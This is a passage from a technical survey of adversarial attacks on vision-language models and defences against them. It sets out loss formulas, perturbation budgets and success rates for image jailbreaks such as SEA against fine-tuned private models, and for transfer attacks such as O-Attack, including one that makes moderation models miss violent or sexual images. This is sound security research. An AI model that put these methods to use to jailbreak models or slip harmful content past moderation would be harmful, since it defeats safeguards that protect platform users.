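Retraining only the vision encoder takes less compute. FARE and Sim-CLIP train CLIP on attacked images while keeping its outputs close to the original ones, so that a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing VLM. AdvXLCLIP instead undergoes CLIP-style training on web-scale data with attacked images from the start, and the VLM's builder must then train the other parts to work with it. Malik and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and ran their strongest attack at 8/255. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering tests. The caption score,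 CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the rest of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

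The best version in the table still loses about two fifths of its correct answers under attack. The averages also hide differences between tasks. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a photograph, FARE lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 42.9% to 31.0%. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the caption score on unaltered images fell to 54.8 and performance under the strongest attack was zero. Models with the robust encoders also produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks, although nobody had trained the encoders for that.

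Other defences clean the image before it reaches the model. The simplest is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may discard the perturbation with it. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B that had to choose one of five products. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible. A fast diffusion purifier lowered accuracy on normal pages by 3.0 points, and with it the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages. With JPEG compression, added noise or coarser colours, at settings that lowered normal accuracy by no more than 3.0 points, the agent chose correctly on at most 40.0% of attacked pages.

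The loss of accuracy and the processing time depend on how the operator runs the purifier. Shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels first, as existing purifiers usually do, lowered accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points because small print became unreadable. Processing the image in full-size tiles with the fast version lowered it by 4.0 points. A slower purifier, with 200 denoising steps, took about a minute per image.

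The 85.0% figure is for an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. An adaptive attacker knows both and includes the defence when computing the perturbation. In an earlier experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression reduced an attack's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising the attack through JPEG raised it back to 53.3%. JPEG's rounding blocks gradients just as Chameleon's tokenizer does, and attackers get around it in much the same way, by substituting a smooth approximation when they compute gradients.

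Attackers can adapt to random defences too. If the operator adds random noise to every image, the attacker averages the loss over many noisy copies and looks for a perturbation that works on most of them. *PDA* (2026) tests its defence, which randomly paraphrases and splits up questions, against an attack of this kind. Malik and colleagues found that noise helped an ordinary LLaVA considerably, even against an attacker who averaged in this way. The noise did not hold up against fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend it only when the attacker does not know exactly what the operator does to the image.

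This gives robust encoders an important advantage for open models. Malik and colleagues measured the results in the table with attacks that used the robust encoder's own gradients, so the results already account for attackers who have the published encoder. A purifier's benefit depends partly on the attacker not knowing about it. An operator can keep its choice of purifier secret, but only a few are common, and an attacker can prepare an image that works against several of them.

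The Circuit Breakers defence acts inside the language model, changing its internal activations to interrupt harmful answers. When Rando and colleagues computed new adversarial images against a Chameleon model protected this way, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to between 0% and 3.8%, although the defence had been trained only on text. They kept the same loss, so an attack designed to defeat the defence might succeed more often. The protected model also often produced gibberish.

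If a user wants the model to work properly, these defences protect against adversarial images made by someone else. They do not restrain someone running a private copy, who can leave out the purifier or put the original encoder back.

### Are white-box results only an upper bound?

If a company deploys an open model unchanged, anyone who can show it a picture can also download its weights. Lin and colleagues point out that any seller or advertiser on a website can compute a perturbation on the open model behind a shopping agent. A common objection to white-box experiments is that they give only an upper bound on what real attackers can do, because attackers rarely see a model's weights. This objection is reasonable for closed models but doesn't apply to open models deployed unchanged.

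A measured success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights can do. It counts only the damaging images that one search found, and a better search may find more. For example, a better search under the same budget reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 26.3% to zero.

The objection is stronger when applied to the rest of the deployed system. In experiments, the attacker often knows the exact question, the preprocessing and the position of the image as well as the weights. In Lin and colleagues' tests, perturbations designed to survive web processing fooled the undefended agent on 37 of 60 shopping pages, and on 31 after the photograph was shrunk, compressed and enlarged again. The *AgentHijack* trials showed that moving the altered picture can also defeat an attack.

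Switching to a different model can weaken an attack even more. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested an attack that makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it is useless. The attack lowered this score by 0.444 to 0.760 on the model used to compute the attack, and by at most 0.051 on any other model. White-box results therefore apply to an ordinary attacker only if the victim runs the same model or a very similar one.

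An attacker who has the weights and wants forbidden answers seldom needs an adversarial image. In Rando and colleagues' experiments, a single image computed on sample requests worked on at most 72.5% of new requests, while removing the direction in the model's activations responsible for refusals worked on 81.3%. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. The ATLAS contest showed that disguising the request may be enough, without any change to the model.

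Adversarial images are more useful against someone else's copy of a model, which the attacker cannot alter. For example, in Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, an open safety filter, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%, Fox and colleagues report. A jailbreak image can also be useful when a company hosts an open model, because customers can compute the image on their own copy but cannot retrain the company's.

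## Attackers who hold a similar model: private versions of an open model

A company that wants its own VLM rarely trains one from scratch. It can download an open model, fine-tune it on its own data, such as insurance claims or medical scans, and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights private. An attacker then has grey-box access, because they can download the original model but can't compute gradients on the private version.

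The attacker uses the original open model to compute an adversarial image, then submits it to the private version. Whether the attack works depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model and whether the attacker allowed for that change.

### How far image jailbreaks transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied this question with more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. They looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests:

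minimise over x: − Σ_n Σ_m log P_m(a_n | r_n, x)

Here r_n is a harmful request, a_n is a helpful answer to it, and m runs over the models under attack. The pixels could take any values. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. A score of 87.5% therefore means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of attacks succeeded.

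The attack succeeded within about 500 gradient steps on every model used to compute the image. But images computed on any one of 30 models had almost no effect on the others, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. An image computed on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an image for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

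The researchers then tried targets much closer to the attacked model. All of them started from the same encoder, language model and untrained projector.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No difference (the attacked model itself) | not comparable | about 87.5% |
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
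| Projector trained alone first, then with the language model | – | no transfer |

The effect weakened steadily with further training, and little of it remained after three passes. Finally, they took nine of these closely related models, computed an image on eight and tested it on the ninth. Scores were close to the maximum for every target except the one whose projector had its own first stage of training, where the image still failed.

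An attacker is unlikely to find eight near-copies of a company's private model, but can make some by fine-tuning the public original in different ways.

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported that image jailbreaks do transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that scoring explains part of the difference. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. LLaVA wrote almost the same harmful answer when Schaeffer's team gave it one of the published example requests with no image.

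Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transfer, and they say that a better search might have changed their findings. One explanation they offer is that there are so many possible images that the search can easily find one that exploits only peculiarities of the attacked models. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has about 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible 20-token text attacks has about 100.

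### Why similarity matters

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on where the attack enters the model. Suppose a simple model computes its output as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both.

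By contrast, adding a vector r to the representation changes the first model's output by w · r and the second model's by w · (Qr). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second model is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. For H = 4,096, that is a little over 1%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an adversarial image is more like an attack on a VLM's representation, because the language model receives only the projector's output and each projector learns its own way of encoding pictures. This is debatable, since all VLMs share pixels as an input, and the proof covers only an idealised pair of models. Their experiments support the argument better. When they compared VLMs just after the projector, no two represented the same pictures similarly. When they bypassed the projector and optimised the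 vectors entering the language model, the attacks transferred. Someone who can only upload a picture can't do this, but the result suggests that the projector is the obstacle to transfer. It also fits the failure on the model whose projector had its own first stage of training.

Fine-tuned versions of one model are much more alike than independently developed models. The same team compared 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Every pair scored above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the input vectors transferred consistently among the 13 versions.

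### Preparing an image for unknown fine-tuning

Attacks do not always transfer, even between closely similar models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, which aims to help publishers recognise unlicensed copies of their models. The publisher shows a suspect model an altered picture and checks for a prearranged, unusual answer. They computed the pictures on LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tried them on versions fine-tuned on six datasets. Pictures made with ordinary PGD produced the chosen answer only 2 to 3% of the time.

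Adding slight random noise to the model's weights at each step of the attack raised the average to 16% for full fine-tuning and 22% for LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The team's own method trains the model to resist while the attack is running:

minimise over x′ maximise over θ′: L(F(x′, q; θ′), y_target)

The picture has to keep working as the weights θ′ change in ways that reduce its effect. Adding this requirement raised the averages to 52% and 55%. Pictures made this way had no substantial effect on unrelated models.

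Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, applied the random-noise idea to jailbreaks. Their method, SEA, assumes an attacker who has the original model but knows nothing about the fine-tuning and can't query the private version while preparing the image. At every step, SEA replaces the weights of the encoder and projector with

θ′ = θ + η, where η ~ N(0, (0.3 s)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the original weights in each layer. Each draw of the noise η represents one way a company might have fine-tuned the model, so the image has to work on many models with similar weights. This gives the attacker something like Schaeffer's group of closely related models without training any of them. The language model's weights stay fixed.

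The attack first optimises the image for 500 steps to make the model more likely to produce a set of toxic sentences, then for another 500 to make it begin its answers to harmful requests with an agreeable opening. Noise in the weights makes the second task harder, so the researchers also instruct the model in each request to start with that opening.

They tested SEA on the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, after fine-tuning different parts of each on 3,927 examples meant to improve safety. The table gives success rates on 520 harmful requests. The ordinary image comes from PGD with no limit on pixel changes.

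| Parts fine-tuned | Ordinary image, 2B | SEA, 2B | Ordinary image, 7B | SEA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 52.2% | 98.9% | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 46.7% | 99.2% | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0% | 96.4% | 0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary adversarial images stopped working once fine-tuning changed the encoder, consistent with earlier failures to find transfer. SEA lost only a few points on the smaller model and about 13 on the larger.

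### What the SEA results measure

These rates come from tests that favour the attacker. The image starts as random noise and its pixels can change without limit, so the rates don't apply to an outsider who has to hide the attack, such as in a product photograph. The 520 test requests also appear to include the 50 used to compute the image. Leaving those out would lower the 86.5% by less than two points.

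The success criterion is a bigger problem. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains the target opening and no refusal phrase, and the added instruction asks for that opening. Nobody checked whether the rest of the answer would help anyone do harm. On the original 2B model, the instruction succeeded 90.4% of the time without an adversarial image.

It did much worse on the fine-tuned models, which allows a fairer test of the image. These are the rates for the 7B model after safety fine-tuning of all three parts:

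| Image | Without the added instruction | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.9% |
| Computed without noise in the weights | 0% | 1.9% |
| Computed with noise in the weights | 17.7% | 86.5% |

An image computed without the noise added nothing to the instruction's effect. An image computed with the noise had some effect by itself and a very large one when combined with the instruction. The instruction alone therefore doesn't account for the 86.5% rate, which measures the image and instruction together. In the main comparison, only SEA had the added instruction, which exaggerates its advantage over ordinary images.

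The toxicity test gives better evidence about the image's effect, because the researchers left the instruction out. They asked the same fine-tuned model to continue 1,225 passages that other researchers had chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text. One classifier, Detoxify, flagged 5.4% of the continuations without an attack, 0.9% with the ordinary image and 49.5% with SEA. Another, Perspective API, flagged 15.1%, 8.2% and 58.2%. The image clearly changed what the model wrote, but it had been optimised on toxic sentences, and abusive language is a different harm from competent help with a crime.

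Wang, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 205,000 general examples, and here the result depended heavily on the criterion for success. After they fine-tuned only its language model, the 7B version failed to refuse 45.4% of harmful requests without any attack, up from 0.4%. With an ordinary image at 16/255, it failed to refuse 91.0% of them but gave the target opening for only 3.5%, so counting missing refusals would have made transfer look excellent.

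Both models are small, and the safety fine-tuning was light compared with what a large company might do. The researchers report that SEA images transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. This limits the attack to descendants of the model the attacker has, but it doesn't show whether a new image computed on Qwen2.5-VL would work against that model's descendants. There appear to be no replications on newer VLMs. The nearest comparison is the random-noise test on LLaVA-1.5, which allowed only small pixel changes, required one particular answer and included no helpful instruction. In that test, 16 to 22% of attempts succeeded. The vulnerability that SEA exploits is probably real, but its size in a current commercial model is unknown.

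### The text route

An attacker who has the original VLM can also use text to attack a private version. Gupta and colleagues computed text jailbreaks on pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and the jailbreaks seemed to transfer better to VLMs that shared a language model with the original pair. Sharing an encoder made little or no difference.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied private versions of eight open language models. They fine-tuned the public original on several tasks, recorded which jailbreaks survived fine-tuning, and trained a simple classifier to predict survival from the original's internal activations. For Llama 2, the classifier was right about 75% of the time using activations from the later layers, even for a fine-tuned version it had not seen. They then searched for prompts that pushed the activations in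 the direction the classifier associated with survival. On average, 63 to 89% of these prompts worked on both the original and its fine-tuned versions, compared with 9 to 40% for ordinary GCG and 13 to 40% for a text adaptation of SEA.

The method doesn't require access to the private model or its training data. If a VLM accepts typed requests, a text attack may therefore be the easier way to exploit an inherited weakness. An image is still useful to an outsider who can't control what the user types.

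### When two models share only an encoder

Two companies may attach different language models to the same public encoder. If neither retrains it and both prepare images the same way, an altered picture produces identical patch vectors in both systems. According to *VEAttack* (2025), another attack on the encoder alone, an attacker needs to disturb the patch vectors because the VLM uses those rather than the single vector CLIP also produces to summarize the whole picture.

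This can be consistent with Schaeffer's finding that a shared encoder did not help jailbreaks transfer, because the two attacks have different aims. An attacker who wants a wrong description can make the patch vectors of a dog image resemble those of an ambulance image. Any VLM built on that encoder has learned to describe such vectors as an ambulance, whatever projector it uses. A jailbreak computed through the whole model may depend on unusual vectors that affect one projector and language model in a particular way. A shared encoder should therefore expose a company more to false descriptions than to jailbreaks. The early meme experiment with a public feature extractor also suggests this.

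### What a downstream company can do

Keeping the original model's name secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can also use the copyright-tracking pictures to find out which open model a service is based on. If each picture worked independently about half the time, at least one of five would reveal the original about 97% of the time. This requires some queries to the service, which the SEA attacker doesn't need.

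In the Qwen2-VL tests, fine-tuning the encoder as well as the language model stopped ordinary attack images but not SEA. Safety examples are still worth including in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned all parts of the 2B model, these examples lowered the success rate of the added instruction alone from 90.4% to 5.8%. General fine-tuning, by contrast, weakened the 7B model's refusals.

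The company can also alter incoming images or remove some of the model's weights. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that adding random noise to their adversarial images reduced the success rate on three LoRA versions from 60–69% to 38–43%, and that blurring helped less. Removing the smallest 10% of the language model's weights lowered the success rate on three fully fine-tuned versions from 53–71% to 38–49%. As with image cleaning in general, these measures can reduce accuracy, and attackers can adapt to them.

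In a more unusual defence, Tan and colleagues secretly reorder and rescale the original model's internal weights before fine-tuning it. These changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same. In tests on descendants of four language models, this defence reduced the success of their text attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. Circuit Breakers, which interrupts harmful answers inside the model, reduced it only to 52–67%.

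The protection must come from the later fine-tuning, because until then the altered model gives the same answers as the original and the same jailbreaks work on it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the protected weights could approximate the secret change. The results are for text attacks, and the defence may work differently against image attacks.

The company can also switch to one of the robust encoders that Malik and colleagues tested, whose protection doesn't depend on secrecy. It would still need to test the resulting model against SEA.

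The company has both the original model and its own version, so it can measure inherited weaknesses before launch. It can compute attacks on the original, with and without noise added to its weights, and count how many work on the private model. The company also hosts the private model, so it keeps the usual controls of a hosted service.

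## Attackers without access to the target: transfer to closed models and queries

An attacker targeting a closed model such as GPT-5.4 has neither its weights nor those of a closely related model. The attacker can still download a public vision encoder, use it to compute an altered image, and upload that image to the closed model. Most published attacks on closed VLMs work this way, usually with encoders from the CLIP family. Other attackers use no weights and instead learn from the closed model's replies or write instructions in the picture.

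### How the standard transfer attack works

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Its developers trained the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, which lets an attacker specify a target either in words or with another picture. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, give the usual loss for a target in words:

L_text = 1 − cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t) )

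Here t is the description the attacker wants, and cos is cosine similarity. With a target picture, the attacker compares two image vectors instead:

L_image = 1 − cos( φ(x + δ), φ(x_target) )

The attacker lowers one of these losses, or a mixture of both, in small gradient steps that keep δ within the budget ε. A photograph of a butterfly can then have a CLIP vector close to that of a man asleep among cats, while people still see a butterfly. The attacker does not interact with the closed model until uploading the finished image.

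The encoder-only attacks described earlier used the victim's own encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation made with a different encoder must change the victim's encoder's output, and that change must then pass through the victim's projector and language model and alter the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much models rely on the same parts of an image. They took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model and, for each pair of models, divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. SigLIP, another public encoder, scored 0.16 with one version of CLIP and 0.10 with another, while LLaVA scored 0.11 with both. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so an attack that concentrates on the patches CLIP relies on may miss the ones the target relies on. Patches chosen for their relevance to a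 caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.22, and the team's own attack concentrates on those.

Attackers also try to keep the image from relying on the quirks of one encoder. They optimize it against several encoders at once, and crop and resize it at random before each step so that many different fragments have to resemble the target.

### From Bard to O-Attack

Fox and colleagues report that the 2023 attack on Google's Bard made the chatbot misdescribe 22% of images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which relies on random cropping and an ensemble of encoders. The paper's subtitle gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one comparison of surrogate ensembles, M-Attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0, but only 17% on Claude 3.5. M-Attack matches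 only a summary of the picture, while FOA-Attack, which Jia and colleagues published later that year, also matches the vectors of individual patches.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, presented O-Attack. Earlier attacks compared images only at the encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP's picture and text vectors already correspond well several layers before the end, and that some of these earlier layers resemble a victim's encoder more than the last one does. O-Attack therefore averages its comparisons over a block of late layers. It also switches off random parts of the encoders at each step, which serves much the same purpose as SEA's noise in the weights. Its loss is

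L = −μ_v + λ_v σ_v² + α( −μ_t + λ_t σ_t² )

μ_v is the average similarity between the altered image and the target image. μ_t is the altered image's average similarity to captions of the target minus its similarity to captions of the original. The variances σ_v² and σ_t² measure how much these scores vary across encoders and random crops, and λ_v, λ_t and α are weights. Penalising the variance favours an image that misleads every encoder moderately over one that misleads a single encoder very well.

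Nie and colleagues computed adversarial images on three public CLIP encoders, with ε at 16/255, and tested them on ten models that they class as commercial. They ran the older attacks on the same task. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
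| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

M-Attack and FOA-Attack used the same three surrogate encoders as O-Attack, so their lower rates come from the method. With a single CLIP encoder, O-Attack still averaged about 60% on six of the models, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with all three. One image took about four minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

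"Commercial" here means that a company sells access to the model. At least four of the ten models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, and some of the others are a company's smaller, cheaper versions. The public models did not inflate the average, since the four that the paper lists as proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, average 81.4% by themselves. On 14 other models the average was 81.7%, ranging from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6.

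Success fell considerably when the attacker could change the picture less:

| Budget (ε) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 81.4% |

The images disrupted question answering as well as description. These six models' average accuracy on questions about the original pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

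### Content moderation and reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested a more harmful use of O-Attack on UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each picture contained a named kind of unsafe content, which could be illegal activity, violence, sexual material or shocking material. GPT-5.5 detected the unsafe content in 76.3% of unaltered pictures and Claude in 65.7%. After O-Attack, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models' wrong answers came with harmless descriptions, such as describing a violent scene as people walking near a wall.

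This is a serious weakness for a platform that relies on such a model, because the person posting the picture needs no reply from the model and can succeed with any harmless description. The test covers general-purpose models answering a direct question. A platform may also use classifiers trained for the task, user reports and matching against known images, and the attack would have to get past those too.

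The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, but a six-point difference could easily be chance in a test of a hundred or so pictures, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable. There is stronger evidence that reasoning is not a reliable defence, likely because the model reasons from patch vectors that already resemble the wrong scene.

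*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a similar result for another transfer attack, VISTA, which succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of the time when the model used extended thinking.

### What the success rates measure

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues had the victim model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A judge model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. The judge's instructions define 0.5 to 0.7 as "same subject but different perspectives or missing details".

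Many successes are therefore partial. In one example, the original image showed a motorboat and the target image showed sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, sometimes with the boat's Yamaha logo still on it. Others called the image surreal or digitally manipulated. These answers might satisfy an attacker who wants to hide the motorboat, but not one who needs a believable false description, especially if the user reads that the image looks edited.

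The judge does not appear to find resemblances by accident. An older and weaker attack, COA, scored only 0.6% on the same ten models. The choice of threshold matters much more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count scores of 0.3 or more as successes, and they rescored one set of VISTA images at stricter thresholds:

| Threshold | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
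| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Three people also judged 300 answers without seeing the scores. They found that 77.7% matched the target, compared with 79.3% under the 0.3 threshold. This suggests that O-Attack's threshold of 0.5 is not too generous if success means getting the main subject across. Near-identical descriptions, which a careful fraud might require, are much rarer.

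Success rates also vary between studies for reasons other than the threshold. M-Attack succeeded 42.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' tests, but 9% of the time in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's, even though they used the looser threshold. Both teams took pictures from the same collections, used the same budget and ran 300 steps. The gap may be due to image size, the choice of encoders or how the picture reached the model. Comparing attacks within one study is therefore safer than comparing rates from two.

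Both papers describe changes of 16/255 as hard to see and support this with numerical measures of distortion. By one measure, O-Attack altered the average colour value by about 9 levels out of 255. That can disappear in foliage or fur, but a careful viewer may notice it as texture on a clear sky or a plain wall. Changes of 8/255 are much fainter, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 they cut VISTA's success rate from 70% to 5% and O-Attack's only from 81.6% to 40%.

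Zhang and colleagues report a higher success rate than O-Attack, 81.7% on GPT-5.4 at 8/255, but their attack is untargeted and succeeds if the model gives any wrong description. Their ε is also an average over the image rather than a cap on each pixel. The attack spreads a fifth of its perturbation budget evenly and concentrates the rest on the parts of the image that matter most. If the map that guides this distribution averages a quarter of its peak value, the pixels with the highest weight can change by up to 27/255. Under an ordinary cap of 8/255, the best older attack they tested reached 63.7%.

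Real services also shrink, compress or otherwise process pictures, which might destroy the perturbation. Nie and colleagues reached the closed models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies, so the images went through whatever processing those companies apply to such requests. Random cropping during the search also prepares an image for such changes. On 50 VISTA images, JPEG compression and resizing left success on GPT-5 between 90% and 96%, compared with 94% without them. Blurring by averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 56%, but would also blur small print for honest users.

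Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy then uploaded 100 images by hand to the three companies' ordinary chat websites, and 92% worked. The average in their main test was 79%, so they may have picked promising images. The trial still shows that perturbations can survive a real upload.

### Why false descriptions transfer when image jailbreaks do not

These attacks transfer, whereas the image jailbreaks described in the previous section failed to transfer between VLMs, even though both kinds of attack alter pixels and start from public models. The two kinds of attack have different aims. This difference accounts for the contrast in transfer when VLMs share an encoder, and it also matters when their encoders differ.

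An attack that makes a model misdescribe an image can target a concept that other models also recognise. Every developer trains its model to recognise a marina, for example, so an image that several encoders place close to pictures of marinas will probably land near them in another encoder too. Jailbreaks lack such a shared target because no ordinary photograph makes models comply with harmful requests in general. The attacker has to search for an unusual combination of features that changes one model's behaviour, and nothing in training would lead other models to react in the same way.

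The moderation results fit this explanation, because the models still applied their rules about unsafe pictures, but to a scene that wasn't in the image.

The two aims can overlap. Fox and colleagues report that *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani and colleagues, 2023) combined an adversarial image with separate text, and that the same image worked with several text prompts. An attacker may be able to use a false perception as part of a jailbreak.

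In 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed a more general rule that attacks on data all models share, such as pixels or words, can transfer, while attacks on a model's own internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations happen to be aligned. Besides the idealised pair of models and the VLM experiments described earlier, they tested the rule on image classifiers and text-only language models.

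For the classifiers, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then searched for a single perturbation that would cause 20 images of one class to be classified as another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not attacked. Perturbations added to a network's internal activations fooled that network but rarely the others. Those at the first internal layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth.

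For the language models, the researchers trained 80 vectors to go in front of a harmful request. Ordinary words could not produce these vectors, so only someone running the model could use them. The vectors jailbroke the attacked model with varying success and had almost no effect on other models of the same width. In earlier work, jailbreaks made of text had transferred between language models.

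Taken literally, the rule does not explain the CLIP results. Jailbreak images and CLIP images are both pixel inputs, so under the rule both should transfer. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying image attacks as attacks on internal representations. But then CLIP images should fail too, because they pass through the same unfamiliar projectors.

The paper's idealised pair of models suggests a better explanation. Pixel attacks transfer between these models because both give the same output for every input. Real models give similar outputs for only some inputs. They largely identify the same things in pictures, but there is no similar reason for a meaningless pattern to have the same effect on whether they comply with a request. On this view, an attack transfers when both models respond similarly to the altered input, wherever the attacker computed the change.

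Nie and colleagues' measurements support this to some extent. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which pictures resemble each other. Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves the score unchanged, so two models can have a high CKA score even if adding the same vector to both would have quite different effects. This does not hinder the CLIP attack, because the attacker supplies a picture and each victim model computes its own vectors from it. However, Nie and colleagues warn that CKA alone does not establish that an attack will transfer.

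This account needs a direct test that changes only the attack's aim and keeps the encoders, search method and victims fixed. The two sets of results also differ in model type, since Gupta and colleagues worked with VLMs that have a separate encoder and projector, while several of O-Attack's victims are natively multimodal.

### Attackers who only send queries

An attacker without a surrogate can try to learn from the target's replies. If the service returns a numerical score S, such as its confidence in a label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small random changes:

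g ≈ average over u of [ (S(x + σu) − S(x)) / σ ] · u

Here u is a random direction and σ is a small step. Each direction requires one query. Simpler methods try a change, keep it if the score moves the right way, and otherwise undo it.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner et al., 2019) tested SimBA, a query-based attack, on Google Cloud Vision, which labelled images and gave a probability for each label. The attack aimed to remove the top three labels from each of 50 random pictures. In one case, labels for weapons replaced those for camera equipment, with no visible change to the picture.

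A chatbot is harder to attack in this way because it returns only text, and a slight change to the image often leaves the reply the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a few hundred queries can test very few of the possible changes. For some aims, the attacker can still measure progress with a number, as ChronoPatch showed by using the length of each response.

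VISTA uses queries only to choose which regions of the picture to perturb most, and computes the perturbation entirely on public encoders. It covers parts of the picture with grey squares and asks a model three questions about each version, including some that suggest the target content. Changes in the replies show which regions the model relies on and where it is easiest to mislead. The attacker can query the target model itself or use an open model, Qwen3-VL, as a stand-in. The table compares VISTA's success at the 0.3 threshold with that of AttackVLM, which estimates gradients from the target model's replies, and FOA-Attack.

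| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM with queries | about 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
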